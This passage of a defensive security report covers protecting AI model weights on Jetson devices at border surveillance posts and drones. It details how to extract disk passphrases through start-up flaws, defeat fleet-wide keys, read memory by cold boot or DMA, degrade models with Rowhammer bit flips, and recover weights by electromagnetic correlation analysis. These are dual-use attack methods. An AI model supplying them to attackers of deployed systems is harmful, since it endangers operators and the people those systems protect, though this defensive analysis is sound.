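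The function is infeasible to reverse, so someone who learns the passphrase can't recover the disk key from it. The text in quotation marks is a fixed label that ensures that keys made for different purposes differ. The disk key is the only secret input, because NVIDIA publishes both labels, the UUID is in the unencrypted header, and someone holding the device can read the ECID.

NVIDIA says the scheme protects against someone removing the disk, but not against a stolen login or a flaw in a background program.

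The cipher mode, AES-XTS, hides data but does not authenticate it, so the guide goes too far when it also says that encryption prevents tampering. An attacker who alters the encrypted bytes can only turn a 16-byte block into noise, but an attacker who copied the disk earlier can write the old blocks back, and they will decrypt correctly. This could restore an old model with a valid signature, so the inference program should check the model's version as well as its signature.

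The disk also starts out unencrypted. Kaiser's *Security Advisory* describes how a newly installed Jetson encrypts its main partition the first time it starts, so the technician never sees the passphrase. But solid-state drives often keep old copies of overwritten data in spare areas, so anything on the disk before that first start may survive unencrypted. The laboratory should copy the model onto the device only after the partition is encrypted.

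### One disk key for the fleet, or 200

The passphrase derivation includes the ECID, so every post gets a different passphrase even if the owner puts the same disk key in every EKB. An assessor who compares two posts' passphrases could wrongly conclude that the posts are independent.

Suppose the government gives all 200 posts the same disk key, and an adversary extracts it from the first post it captures. The adversary can then compute the passphrase of any other post whose ECID and disk UUID it can read, and no longer needs to keep the posts it attacks. If a post uses an external drive, agents can copy the drive, decrypt the copy elsewhere and return later to write an altered model onto the original. The post would still pass every start-up check. Posts that use the AGX Orin's soldered flash are harder to attack this way, because agents would have to remove the chip or defeat secure boot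 to read it.

| Secret taken from one post | What it opens if all 200 share it | What it opens if each has its own |
|---|---|---|
| LUKS passphrase | All 200 disks | One disk |
| Disk key in the EKB | All 200 disks, given each post's ECID and UUID | One disk |
| OemK1 | All 200 EKBs and every key in them | One EKB |

The first row is possible even though the ECID differs on every chip, because NVIDIA's guide also allows owners to derive a generic key without the ECID. If a technician then copies one encrypted disk to the whole fleet, all the posts have the same UUID and so the same passphrase.

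Giving each post its own key protects the posts that the adversary has not captured, including their stored pictures, their radio credentials and the correctness of their output. It does not protect the weights, because every post has a copy.

Separate keys take more work because the owner has to build 200 different EKBs and match each to a serial number. When a software release needs a new key in the EKB, as OE4T warned about release 35.5.0, the owner has to rebuild all 200. The owner can reduce the record-keeping by deriving each post's disk key from its serial number and a master secret that never leaves the laboratory's hardware security module. The laboratory then has only one secret to back up, but its theft would expose the whole fleet.

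Some owners encrypt their storage with a publicly known key. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Disk Encryption for AGX Orin with prompt asking for passphrase*, a user who wanted encryption without secure boot installed the disk key printed in NVIDIA's example. A drive encrypted this way looks protected, but anyone who has read the example knows the formula's only secret input. The script that checks the fuse file for sample values should also check the disk keys.

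CVE-2026-24148, the machine-ID flaw mentioned earlier, is one of three Jetson flaws that NVIDIA disclosed in March 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-24148* attributes the flaw, which can also allow data tampering, to an insecure default during initialisation. Linux normally creates the machine ID the first time it starts, so even after fixing the flaw, the owner should clear the ID from the master image before copying the image. An inspector can check for duplicates by listing the IDs of the whole fleet.

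### How early start-up code gave the key away

Linux can't run from an encrypted disk until the disk is unlocked, so it starts from the initrd, a small temporary file system that the bootloader loads into memory. A script in the initrd requests the passphrase from a service, unlocks the disk and then shuts the service down. The initrd has to be stored unencrypted.

The other two March flaws were both in this stage. According to CERT.hr, the initrd in CVE-2026-24153 left the passphrase service running, so a later program could also request the passphrase. CVE-2026-24154 let start-up arguments run as commands. An alert circulated by ADGM lists Jetson Linux 35.6.4, 36.5 and 38.4 as the releases that fix the March flaws.

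Researchers at ONEKEY, the European product-security company where Quentin Kaiser works, found another flaw in the same releases on 13 May 2026 during an audit. The initrd script read its disk-encryption settings from a file and passed one of them to the Linux command interpreter without checking it. An attacker could write their own settings file to an unencrypted partition, then change a start-up option so that the script read that file. The attacker's commands then ran with full privileges while the passphrase service was still running, so they could request the passphrase as the legitimate program does.

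Kaiser confirmed that this worked on a device whose disk was already encrypted, and that secure boot did not prevent it. Secure boot had checked NVIDIA's unaltered script, but the settings that the script read were unsigned. An attacker needs physical access but no password. Kaiser scores the flaw at 7.0 (high) on version 4 of the severity scale.

| Jetson Linux line | March flaws fixed in | Releases Kaiser lists as affected | ONEKEY flaw fixed in |
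|---|---|---|---|
| 35.x | 35.6.4 | 35.6.4 | 35.6.5 |
| 36.x | 36.5 | 36.5.0 | 36.5.2 |
| 38.x (Thor only) | 38.4 | 38.2.0, 38.2.1, 38.4.0 | No fix when ONEKEY published |
| 39.x | Not listed | 39.2.0 | 39.2.1 |

An operator who had installed the March fixes was therefore still exposed. Older releases are probably affected too, since Kaiser also mentions reaching the passphrase service on 36.4.3. Kaiser calls that result a bypass of CVE-2026-24153, but 36.4.3 predates the release that fixed CVE-2026-24153, so the result does not by itself show that the March fix failed. The better evidence is that 36.5.0 is on the affected list. The March fix could not have helped much anyway, because the device needs the service to open its own disk, so the service has to be running when the attacker's commands run.

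ONEKEY reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 20 May. NVIDIA reproduced it by 17 June, and on 13 August it said it had a fix but wanted more time to warn its partners. ONEKEY extended its usual 90-day deadline by two weeks and published on 3 September, 106 days after the report. NVIDIA had not supplied a CVE number by then, and many organisations rely on CVE numbers to find out what to patch.

NVIDIA published another bulletin on 24 November. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026), it covers ten flaws in Jetson and the related IGX Thor, one critical and eight high. Security NEXT describes three of them: a memory error in video software, an out-of-bounds write on Orin and a null-pointer crash. None of these is ONEKEY's flaw, so an operator should check the other seven against Kaiser's description. Until NVIDIA confirms a fix for 38.x, anyone running that line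 on a Thor should assume it is vulnerable, or consider moving to 39.2.1.

Kaiser recommends that operators who cannot update immediately put a password on UEFI's device menu and set the start-up delay to zero, so that someone with a keyboard can't change the option the attack needs. Kaiser also advises burning OemK1, and ideally SecurityMode, because a better-equipped attacker could replace the EKB on a device that still has the default OemK1.

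Installing the fixed release may not be enough, because an adversary could put the old signed initrd back on its unencrypted partition. The owner should add the old files to UEFI's list of rejected software, or retire the key that signed them, and then test whether the device still starts with the old initrd.

If an adversary may already have used the flaw on a post, the owner also has to replace the keys. The passphrase is the same at every boot because its inputs do not change. Changing the passphrase alone does not help if the adversary copied the LUKS header, since the old passphrase and the old header still give the master key. The owner has to put a new disk key in the EKB and re-encrypt the whole disk under a new master key.

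Kaiser considers NVIDIA's design sound and describes the patch, which removes the unsafe calls and checks each setting, as decent looking. That is fair to the cryptography, but the design gives the passphrase to the first program that requests it, and in 2026 researchers found three ways to exploit the stage in which this happens. A stricter design would tie the key to a measurement of the software and settings used at start-up, so that changing an option would change the measurement and prevent the key's release. PCs do this with a security component called a trusted platform module (TPM). NVIDIA's *JetPack 6.1 Release Notes* announced a firmware TPM for Orin, which could hold a disk key in this way. An owner who builds on it should test that changing the start-up options prevents the disk from opening.

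### Choosing what releases the key

| Choice | What a captor gets with a post that is switched off | Cost to an unattended post |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic unlock | The encrypted disk and the means to open it, inside the chip | Almost none |
| PIN or token | The encrypted disk, without the PIN or token | A visit after every restart |
| Key sent over the network | The encrypted disk and the post's credentials for requesting the key | No start-up while the link is down |
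| Separate encryption for the model | The model file, encrypted twice | A slower start and another key to manage |

Automatic unlock suits a post that must restart unattended after a storm. However, an adversary who captures the post can restart it as many times as they like, and a single flaw in the boot ROM, the TEE or the initrd may be enough to expose the data. The secret also stays in the device permanently, so a technique discovered in 2030 can be used to decrypt the storage of a post captured in 2027.

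#### A PIN or token

The forum user mentioned above wanted a prompt like the one in BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, but the device unlocked itself. LUKS can accept a human passphrase, but its header has several slots, and the passphrase for any one slot opens the disk. A technician who adds a PIN but leaves the automatic passphrase in place therefore lets an adversary unlock the disk without the PIN. The owner should either remove the automatic passphrase or combine it with the PIN into a single secret. An inspector can list the occupied slots and ask the owner to account for each one.

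A short PIN is weak if the adversary can test guesses on their own computers. A six-digit PIN has a million possible values. If each guess takes a second, one computer can try them all in 11.6 days and 100 computers in less than three hours. Six words chosen at random from a list of 7,776 have about 2.2 × 10^23 combinations, which the same 100 computers would need about 70 trillion years to try.

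A TPM usually protects a short PIN by refusing further guesses after several mistakes. The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026) reports physical attacks that get around this lockout on AMD and some Intel PCs, reducing the time to find a PIN from years to days. Nobody appears to have shown this on a Jetson, but an owner who relies on Orin's firmware TPM should check whether restoring an earlier copy of the flash also resets the count of wrong guesses.

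The main objection to manual unlocking at the 200 posts is the travel. If each post restarts six times a year, technicians have to make 1,200 visits, more than three a day, along a contested border. Manual unlocking suits a drone much better, because its crew is beside it when they connect the battery. They can plug in a token, wait for the disk to unlock and remove the token before launch, since leaving it in the socket would be no more secure than automatic unlocking.

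#### A key from headquarters

A post can also start a minimal system, identify itself to headquarters by radio and receive its disk key in reply. The key is only 32 or 64 bytes, so even a poor link can carry it. If headquarters knows that a post has been captured, it can refuse the request, leaving the captor with an encrypted disk and no key on board to extract.

That benefit depends on headquarters noticing a theft quickly. If headquarters hears from each post once a day, an adversary may have nearly a day to restart a stolen post within radio range and receive the key as usual. Headquarters can reduce this risk by having a person approve unexpected restarts, or by requiring signed evidence of the software the post started with (attestation). Each post must also store unique credentials on board, protected by the same fuses and TEE.

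However, an adversary can use this protection to disable the fleet. Cutting a post's power and jamming its radio disables the post for as long as the jamming lasts, without anyone touching the disk. The initrd also has to include radio drivers and networking code, which adds software to the stage where the 2026 flaws appeared.

#### A second layer for the model file

The owner can encrypt the engine file separately, so that unlocking the disk does not reveal it. If the processor decrypts a gigabyte a second, this adds 0.1 seconds to startup for a 100-megabyte vehicle detector and 3.5 seconds for the 3.5-gigabyte language model. The inference program then runs at its normal speed, with the weights decrypted in memory.

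How much protection this adds depends on where the second key is kept. If it is in a file on the encrypted disk, anyone who has unlocked the disk also has the second key. If a second trusted application releases it, the ONEKEY attack might have exposed it as well, unless that application stays unavailable until the main system is running. A key sent from headquarters and held only in memory at the post adds the most protection.

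This suggests combining automatic unlocking with a key sent from headquarters for the 200 posts. Each post opens its disk automatically with its own key, so it can restart after a power cut and report its condition. The disk holds a less valuable detector, which runs at once. The good model stays encrypted until headquarters sends its key, which the post loses whenever it loses power. If jamming blocks the key after a restart, the post still works, but with the less accurate detector. Someone who captures a post that is switched off cannot recover the good model from it, even by exploiting a boot ROM flaw, provided the post never wrote the key or a decrypted copy of the model to disk. A captor who keeps the post running can instead attack the decrypted copy in memory.

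### What US rules require for classified data

US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive but unclassified information must use cryptographic modules validated under FIPS 140-3, a government standard, or its predecessor, FIPS 140-2, while those certificates remain valid. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and the government then issues a certificate for a particular version on named platforms. Under the government's schedule, FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list in September 2026, which makes them unsuitable for new purchases.

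NVIDIA's disk-encryption guide says that the key derivation follows a NIST recommendation, but it does not mention FIPS. A salesperson may present this as FIPS compliance. FIPS validation applies only to a specific piece of software or hardware that a laboratory has tested, so an untested program that uses the same algorithm does not qualify. The buyer should ask for the certificate number and check that the certificate covers the module version and the processor in the device.

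Classified data needs more protection than this. An agency can use equipment that the National Security Agency (NSA) certifies for the purpose, or follow NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme. For stored data, the programme requires two independent layers of encryption, such as a self-encrypting drive and another company's file-encryption product, so that a flaw in one should not expose the data. Both products must be on NSA's list of approved components, and the agency must register the finished system with NSA.

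Jetson's built-in scheme does not meet these requirements by itself. It is a single layer, and encrypting the model file with a second key from the same TEE would not add an independent one. NSA also requires AES with 256-bit keys, while NVIDIA specifies AES-XTS "with a key length of 256 bits". XTS splits its key into two halves, so if 256 bits is the total, the disk has only AES-128. The owner can check the LUKS header, which shows 512 bits when the disk uses AES-256. The automatic passphrase is 16 bytes long, or 128 bits at most. No one can guess a random 128-bit value, but an accreditor applying the rules strictly may still reject it.

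An integrator could make a Jetson part of an approved system by adding approved products. The AGX Orin can use an external drive, so one encryption layer could be an approved self-encrypting drive and the other an approved software product, if the integrator can find one that runs on Arm processors. Classified data, including any in logs and temporary files, would have to stay off the module's built-in flash.

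Unattended startup is the harder problem. NSA's layered designs protect data while a device is off or nobody has authenticated to it. If a post supplies both passwords itself, that protection ends a few seconds after a captor connects a battery. The operator would have to agree with NSA on how to verify that the post is still in friendly hands, and the most plausible method is to require a key from headquarters.

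Certification would not have stopped the ONEKEY attack either, because the encryption worked correctly and the start-up script released the passphrase to the attacker. A government that wants approval for its posts should therefore have someone attack the initrd as well as check the certificates. Before doing either, it should ask whether the posts need to hold classified data.

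## Protecting the model while it runs

Once the inference program has loaded the engine file, disk encryption no longer protects the weights. A surveillance post that runs for a year without a restart holds a readable copy of its model throughout.

Jetson's standard tools do little to protect a model while it runs. In *How to secure code and model weights on external access on Jetson Orin*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, deepd asked how to keep outside evaluators of a device from getting its code and weights. The replies pointed to the security guide and suggested disk encryption, which would not stop an evaluator with an administrator's password.

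### What an administrator can copy

Linux keeps ordinary users out of each other's programs, but an administrator can read any program's memory, attach a debugger to it or replace the libraries it uses. An intruder who gains those rights through a software flaw can do the same. The intruder can reach the weights this way because the processor and GPU share one memory. The weights are probably easiest to copy when the program passes the decrypted engine to TensorRT, because a copy of the engine will run on any matching Jetson.

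A remote intruder still has to send the copy out. Over a radio link of one megabit per second, a 100-megabyte vehicle detector takes about 13 minutes to send, and the 3.5-gigabyte language model takes nearly eight hours. An alarm on unusual outgoing traffic could therefore catch the theft of the language model, but the transfer of the detector might finish before anyone checked the alarm.

### What memory encryption covers

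Orin can encrypt everything it stores in its memory chips. NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption* covers the AGX Orin, Orin NX, Orin Nano and AGX Thor. The memory controller uses AES-XTS with 128-bit keys to encrypt data on its way to the chips and decrypt it on the way back. Software needs no changes, and NVIDIA says the added delay is low.

Memory encryption has been on by default for Orin since Jetson Linux 35.2.1, released in January 2023. A device that still has its original software from 2022 may lack it. The MB1 bootloader turns encryption on according to two settings in its configuration table. On a device without fused keys, someone with a cable could install a table that leaves encryption off or limits it to part of the memory. An assessor should look for the bootloader's message that encryption is enabled and check that the encrypted range covers the whole memory.

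This encryption protects against someone who taps the wires or reads the chips directly, but not against an administrator, because the memory controller decrypts data for any program that Linux allows to read it.

### Why the GPU stays outside the TEE

Running the whole model in the TEE would prevent an intruder who controlled Linux from copying the weights, because even a Linux administrator cannot read the TEE's reserved memory. But the model would have to run on the CPU, because CUDA and TensorRT are Linux software and NVIDIA does not appear to document any way for a trusted application to use the GPU.

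The reserved memory is also small. The default on Thor is 80MB, according to a reply in *Does OP-TEE on Jetson Thor support hardware-accelerated encryption and decryption?* The owner can configure more, but *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) notes that OP-TEE's total is fixed at boot, so Linux can't use any memory given to the TEE.

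Speed is often a tighter limit than memory. Suppose a trusted application uses one processor core that performs 10 billion multiply-and-add steps a second. MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, needs about 300 million steps per picture, which would take 30 milliseconds. ResNet-50, a common larger classifier, needs about 4.1 billion, which would take 0.4 seconds. With 8-bit weights, ResNet-50 would fit in Thor's default allocation at 26MB, but it would be too slow to guide a drone.

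Data-centre GPUs do not have this problem. "Confidential computing" extends the processor's TEE to the GPU (Red Hat, 2026). The owner starts the GPU in a special mode, checks signed evidence of its identity and state, and encrypts the traffic between processor and GPU. NVIDIA introduced this with its Hopper generation and has continued it in Blackwell and Rubin. Some CUDA functions and developer tools do not work in this mode, according to NVIDIA's operations guide.

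Thor may not have the same protection, even though it has a Blackwell GPU. An unsigned reply in *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor* says the feature seems to be only for separate graphics cards. A buyer who needs it should get a written answer from NVIDIA before ordering Thor modules.

### Decrypting the model only in memory

The simplest partial remedy is to encrypt the engine file separately, as described earlier, and decrypt it only in memory. The inference program passes the decrypted engine to TensorRT, then overwrites the key and its own decrypted copy. TensorRT's copy has to stay in memory because the GPU uses it.

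An intruder who arrives later can still copy the weights from memory, but can't use the key to decrypt the next model headquarters sends.

Some ordinary Linux features can still write the decrypted model to disk. When memory runs short, Linux may move part of a program's data to a swap file. After a crash, it may save the program's entire memory for debugging. The owner should turn off both, or at least confirm that the files go to an encrypted partition. To test this, a laboratory can load a model containing a distinctive sequence of weights, force a crash, and search the unlocked disk for that sequence.

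Memory can also run out during loading. If the program decrypts the whole 3.5-gigabyte language model before TensorRT makes its own copy, the two copies need 7 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of an 8GB Orin Nano. Decrypting the file in pieces as TensorRT reads it avoids holding two full copies at once.

### Splitting the model

Researchers have tried to combine the TEE's secrecy with the GPU's speed by dividing the model. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a sensitive part runs in the TEE and a public part runs in the normal world. Researchers disagree about which part is sensitive, and different schemes hide the first layers of the network, the middle layers, the last layers or only the nonlinear operations between layers.

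#### An early scheme

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) hides a model's last layers by running them in OP-TEE. The normal world runs the early layers and passes the intermediate result to OP-TEE. The main purpose is to stop attackers from finding out whether a particular example was in the training data, and the last layers hold much of what a classifier has learned about individual training examples. Hiding a single layer achieved this and reduced performance by 3%, while filling the TEE's available memory reduced it by up to 10%.

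Those percentages would probably be higher on a Jetson, because they come from runs on the processor alone, where the unprotected version was already slow. If the GPU finishes its part of a model in 5 milliseconds and the TEE takes another 5, the delay doubles, even if 5 milliseconds would be a small fraction of a processor-only run.

#### Rebuilding the hidden layers

An attacker often does not need the hidden part of the model. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) tested several split schemes against an attacker who can read everything outside the TEE. Most developers retrain a public model, so the attacker can start from a public model too. The attacker copies the exposed layers from the device, fills the gaps with the public model's matching layers, and trains the result to reproduce the device's answers.

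The researchers found that existing schemes were vulnerable to this, and that no single choice of hidden layers balanced secrecy and speed well for every model and dataset. Hiding the entire model avoided the problem but made inference up to 50 times slower.

The researchers' own design, TEESlice, divides the model before training. The developer leaves a public model unchanged, trains small private additions to it, and puts only those in the TEE, so the exposed part contains nothing an attacker couldn't download. The researchers report the same protection as hiding the whole model, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier schemes. Anyone who steals a government's drive would also get only a public model and some encrypted additions.

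#### Hiding the scales

TSQP, a more recent design, suits models with 8-bit weights, which are common on Jetson. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, TSQP leaves the 8-bit arithmetic in the normal world and hides only the "re-quantisation scales" in the TEE.

An 8-bit model stores each weight as a small integer *q* and recovers its approximate real value by multiplying by a scale *s*. A layer multiplies integer weights by integer inputs and adds the products. The sum is too large for 8 bits, so the model converts it for the next layer:

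output = round(M × sum), where M = (weight scale × input scale) / output scale

Someone who copies the integers without the values of M has an incomplete model. With one scale per channel, ResNet-50 has about 27,000 scales and 25.6 million weights, so the secret part takes up roughly 110 kilobytes and fits easily in a TEE.

The integers still show the relative sizes of the weights in each channel, and fitting 27,000 missing numbers is far easier than training 25 million. TSQP therefore also makes the exposed parameters less similar to the originals, and a monitor checks for tampering. An assessor should find out how any such design hides the numbers that cross between the two worlds. An intruder who sees a sum of 12,000 enter the TEE and an output of 60 leave it can divide the output by the sum to get the scale, 0.005.

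Traffic is another concern, because ResNet-50 produces about 11 million intermediate values per picture. Passing each one through the TEE as a 32-bit sum would mean 44MB of traffic per picture, spread over some 50 round trips. TensorRT normally converts the sums within the same GPU operation that computes them, so an owner would have to break up the engine and lose some of its speed. According to the survey, TEE defences generally shift the overhead to secure memory, coordination between the two worlds and connecting the accelerator.

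Other recent designs are more selective about which parts of the model they hide. *TensorShield* (2025), for instance, puts only the most critical groups of weights in the TEE. An operator considering any of these designs should repeat the theft on its own model and device, then compare the accuracy of the stolen copy with an imitation trained only on the model's outputs. If the stolen copy is much more accurate, the attacker is getting useful information from the exposed layers.

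Each scheme also adds inference code to the TEE, which on a Jetson guards the disk keys. A flaw in that code could let an attacker into the TEE, where they might reach the keys. For the 200 surveillance posts, whose disk keys also protect their radio credentials, a split scheme is probably not worth this risk unless its secret part is very small and simple.

### Reading the memory chips

An attacker who captures the device but has no password can still attack its memory hardware. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, warns that TrustZone, the Arm technology on which Jetson's TEE depends, does not by itself protect data in memory. Orin's memory encryption is therefore important even for software running inside the TEE.

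#### After power loss

Memory chips lose their contents gradually when the power goes off, and cold slows the loss. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) found that chips cooled to about −50°C typically lost less than 1% of their bits in ten minutes without power. The researchers could move them to another computer and read out encryption keys. Newer chips may lose their contents faster, but winter temperatures at a mountain post would still slow the loss.

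On an Orin with memory encryption, a captor who moves the memory chips to another board should find only encrypted data. If the captor instead restarts the device with the chips in place, the same memory controller will decrypt what it reads. Secure boot should stop the captor from running a program that copies the old contents, and a new encryption key at each start would make them unreadable even if such a program ran. NVIDIA's guide does not specify whether the key changes. A laboratory can test this by filling memory with a known pattern, quickly restarting an unfused module and looking for the pattern.

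The weights stay intact in memory during deep sleep, so an operator who needs secrecy should shut the device down fully or unload the model before the device sleeps.

#### On the memory bus

An attacker can also put a probe between the memory chips and the processor while the device runs. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) did this to Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000, and extracted the keys used to prove that those servers are genuine. The memory was encrypted, but the encryption was deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted bytes. The researchers could work out secrets by watching which values repeated.

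AES-XTS, which Orin uses, has this property. Even so, a probe would reveal little about Orin's weights, because a weight that never changes produces encrypted bytes that never change. The order and size of the reads could still reveal the number of layers and their dimensions. The servers in that research also had removable memory modules, whereas Orin's chips are soldered, so an attacker would need to rework the board, which is well within the means of an OC4 laboratory with a captured post.

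#### Through expansion ports

PCI Express devices, such as external drives and network cards, can read and write memory without involving the processor. This direct memory access (DMA) makes them fast, but a malicious card could use it to copy the model. Memory encryption may not help, because the memory controller decrypts data for any component it allows to read.

The defence is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits each device to the memory that Linux has assigned to it. Arm calls its version an SMMU, and Orin has one. *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, 2019) used a fake network card to show that switching on an IOMMU isn't always enough, because major operating systems, including Linux, exposed more memory to the card than they needed to.

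The owner should disable unused ports and have a laboratory connect a test card that tries to read memory outside its allocation. The test should run both during start-up, before Linux has set the limits, and afterwards. On an Orin NX or Nano, the external drive is itself a PCI Express device, so an agent who swaps it for a malicious one may not need a spare port.

### Flipping bits

An attacker who can't read a model may still be able to ruin it. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows that sit very close together. In an attack called Rowhammer, the attacker repeatedly opens one row, which makes charge leak from its neighbours. If enough leaks before the next refresh, a bit changes. The attacker only needs to run a program that reads its own memory very quickly.

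*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with 48GB of GDDR6 memory. The researchers attacked four memory banks with error correction switched off and produced eight bit flips. One flip was enough to cut an image classifier's accuracy by 56% to 80%, depending on which of five models they attacked.

A single bit can do so much damage because 16-bit floating-point numbers use five of their bits for an exponent. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768 and swamps everything else in its layer. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a flip changes it by at most 128 steps, roughly the largest weight the format can hold. Converting a model to 8 bits for speed therefore also makes it less fragile, although its scales are usually still floating-point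 numbers.

The attack has improved quickly. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA Ampere cards, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 experiment. Memory chips try to detect rows that a program opens too often and refresh their neighbours. Earlier attacks on GPUs diverted this defence by opening decoy rows as often as the real targets, which wasted much of the available time. The new attack opens the targets far more often than the decoys and times its pattern to avoid the moments when the defence acts.

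It also defeats error correction, which NVIDIA had recommended as the main remedy. The correction on these cards can repair one wrong bit in a small block and detect two, but three wrong bits can pass as valid data. On an A6000 with correction switched on, Lin and colleagues caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which made the GPU unusable until a reset. They also gained full administrator rights. An attacker who gained those rights on a Jetson could then copy the weights.

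#### Whether Orin is vulnerable

No published experiment appears to show bit flips in Orin's memory. All the cards in these two studies use GDDR6, while Orin uses LPDDR5, a low-power type with different chips and defences. But low-power memory can also be vulnerable. The 2025 study cites earlier work that flipped bits in LPDDR4 after as few as 4,800 row openings, compared with 10,000 for ordinary DDR4 of the same generation.

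The closest evidence comes from *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested an AGX Orin 64GB. The attack exploited refresh management, a Rowhammer defence that counts how often programs open rows in each part of the memory and briefly delays access when the count gets high. A GPU program without special rights measured those delays and identified which of 25 test programs was running on the processor, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false identifications) of 93.5%. It did the same for 50 websites, scoring 92.1%.

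This leaks what a device is doing but not its weights. However, it shows that an ordinary GPU program on Orin can bypass the caches and reach the memory chips often enough to trigger the defence, which is one requirement of a Rowhammer attack. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also used the delays to slow another program by a factor of 4.8 on a desktop card. A similar slowdown on a drone could make its detections too late to be useful.

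In 2025, NVIDIA advised customers to enable error correction to protect against Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists Jetson among the product families covered by this advice, but most Jetson owners cannot follow it. According to a reply in *Do Jeston series have error correction code (ECC)?*, only the Industrial version of the AGX Orin supports error correction for main memory. OSG (2026), a group that shares computing resources among researchers, summarises NVIDIA's August 2026 advice as combining error correction with an IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets, and reviewing who shares the GPU.

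The last of these matters most for the surveillance posts. All the attacks require the attacker to run their own program on the GPU, and they have no easy way to do that on a post that runs only the operator's signed inference program. A vehicle computer on which several contractors run GPU software is much more exposed, so its owner has a good reason to choose the Industrial module.

An operator can also check the model for damage from any cause by having the device run a few stored pictures through it every hour and compare the scores with those recorded in the laboratory. If the scores differ by more than a small tolerance, the device reloads the engine and reports the fault. This check catches a bit flip that wrecks the model but may miss one that affects only a single type of vehicle, so the stored pictures should include every class.

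### Choosing by model size

The estimates below again assume that one core runs 10 billion steps a second. They use Thor's 80MB as a guide to the TEE's default memory, so Orin owners should check the actual allocation on their device.

| Model | Size | Running entirely in the TEE | More practical protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier (MobileNetV2, 8-bit) | 3.4MB | Fits, about 30 milliseconds a picture | The TEE, if that is fast enough |
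| Larger classifier (ResNet-50, 8-bit) | 26MB | Fits, about 0.4 seconds a picture | The TEE for still images, otherwise a public base with private additions |
| Vehicle detector | 100MB | Needs a larger allocation and is probably too slow | Decryption only in memory, with a key from headquarters |
| Language model (7 billion weights, 4-bit) | 3.5GB | Impractical | Decryption only in memory, or a public model |

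Sometimes the owner can divide the task instead of the network. A public detector on the GPU can find every vehicle in a picture, and a small secret classifier in the TEE can decide which ones matter. An intruder who controls Linux can copy the detector but not the classifier's weights. The intruder can still show the classifier pictures and record its answers, so it should return as little as possible, such as a yes or no without a confidence score.

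Giving the TEE more memory would not help the language model much. Even if all 3.5 gigabytes of weights fit, one CPU core would need about 0.7 seconds for each word fragment, roughly 40 times as long as the GPU would need at its full memory speed. If the TEE had to load and decrypt the weights in pieces at one gigabyte per second, each fragment would take at least 3.5 seconds.

Keeping only a secret adapter in the TEE looks more promising. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, as few as 4 million for a model of this size, that adjusts a public language model. But common adapters are linear, so an intruder who records enough of an adapter's inputs and outputs can solve for its weights with ordinary algebra. An owner who must keep a language model secret from anyone who captures the Jetson should run that model at headquarters and put a public one on the device.

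## Testing for electromagnetic leakage of weights

An adversary who captures a surveillance post may be able to recover some of its model's weights without logging in, defeating secure boot or unlocking the disk. The post runs its model whenever it has power, and the electromagnetic field around its GPU varies with the numbers being processed. Researchers have used that field to recover some of a model's weights from two Jetson boards without exploiting any software flaw. Nobody appears to have published a recovery of a complete model from a GPU this way.

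### Guessing a weight from bit flips

A neural network multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. A GPU can't add hundreds of products in one step, so it keeps a running total (the partial sum) in a register, a small store inside the processor. When a new product changes the partial sum, some of the register's bits flip. Each flip draws a little current, so the more bits an update flips, the stronger the electromagnetic field it usually gives off.

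Suppose an attacker knows the inputs and wants to find one weight. Correlation analysis works like this:

1. Record a trace for each of many different inputs.
2. Guess a value for the weight.
3. For each input, calculate the partial sum that this guess would produce, and count the bits that would flip.
4. Measure how closely those counts correlate with the strength of the signal at the moment of the update.
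5. Repeat for every possible value of the weight, and keep the guess with the strongest correlation.

In the example below, the register holds 7 (00111 in binary) before each update, and the secret weight is 3. An input of 5 adds 15, so the register changes to 22 (10110) and two bits flip. The signal strengths are invented and equal about 10 units per flip plus some noise.

| Input | Measured signal | Flips if weight is 1 | Flips if 2 | Flips if 3 | Flips if 4 |
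|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 39 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 22 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 18 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 41 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Correlation with signal** | | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.99 | −0.14 |

The attacker concludes that the weight is 3. They can now calculate the new partial sum and use it to attack the next weight.

The first multiplication is a poor target. The register starts at zero, and doubling a binary number only shifts its bits, so weights of 3 and 6 would flip the same number of bits for every input. Brosch, Probst and colleagues found in simulations that later register updates distinguish candidate weights better (*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, 2026).

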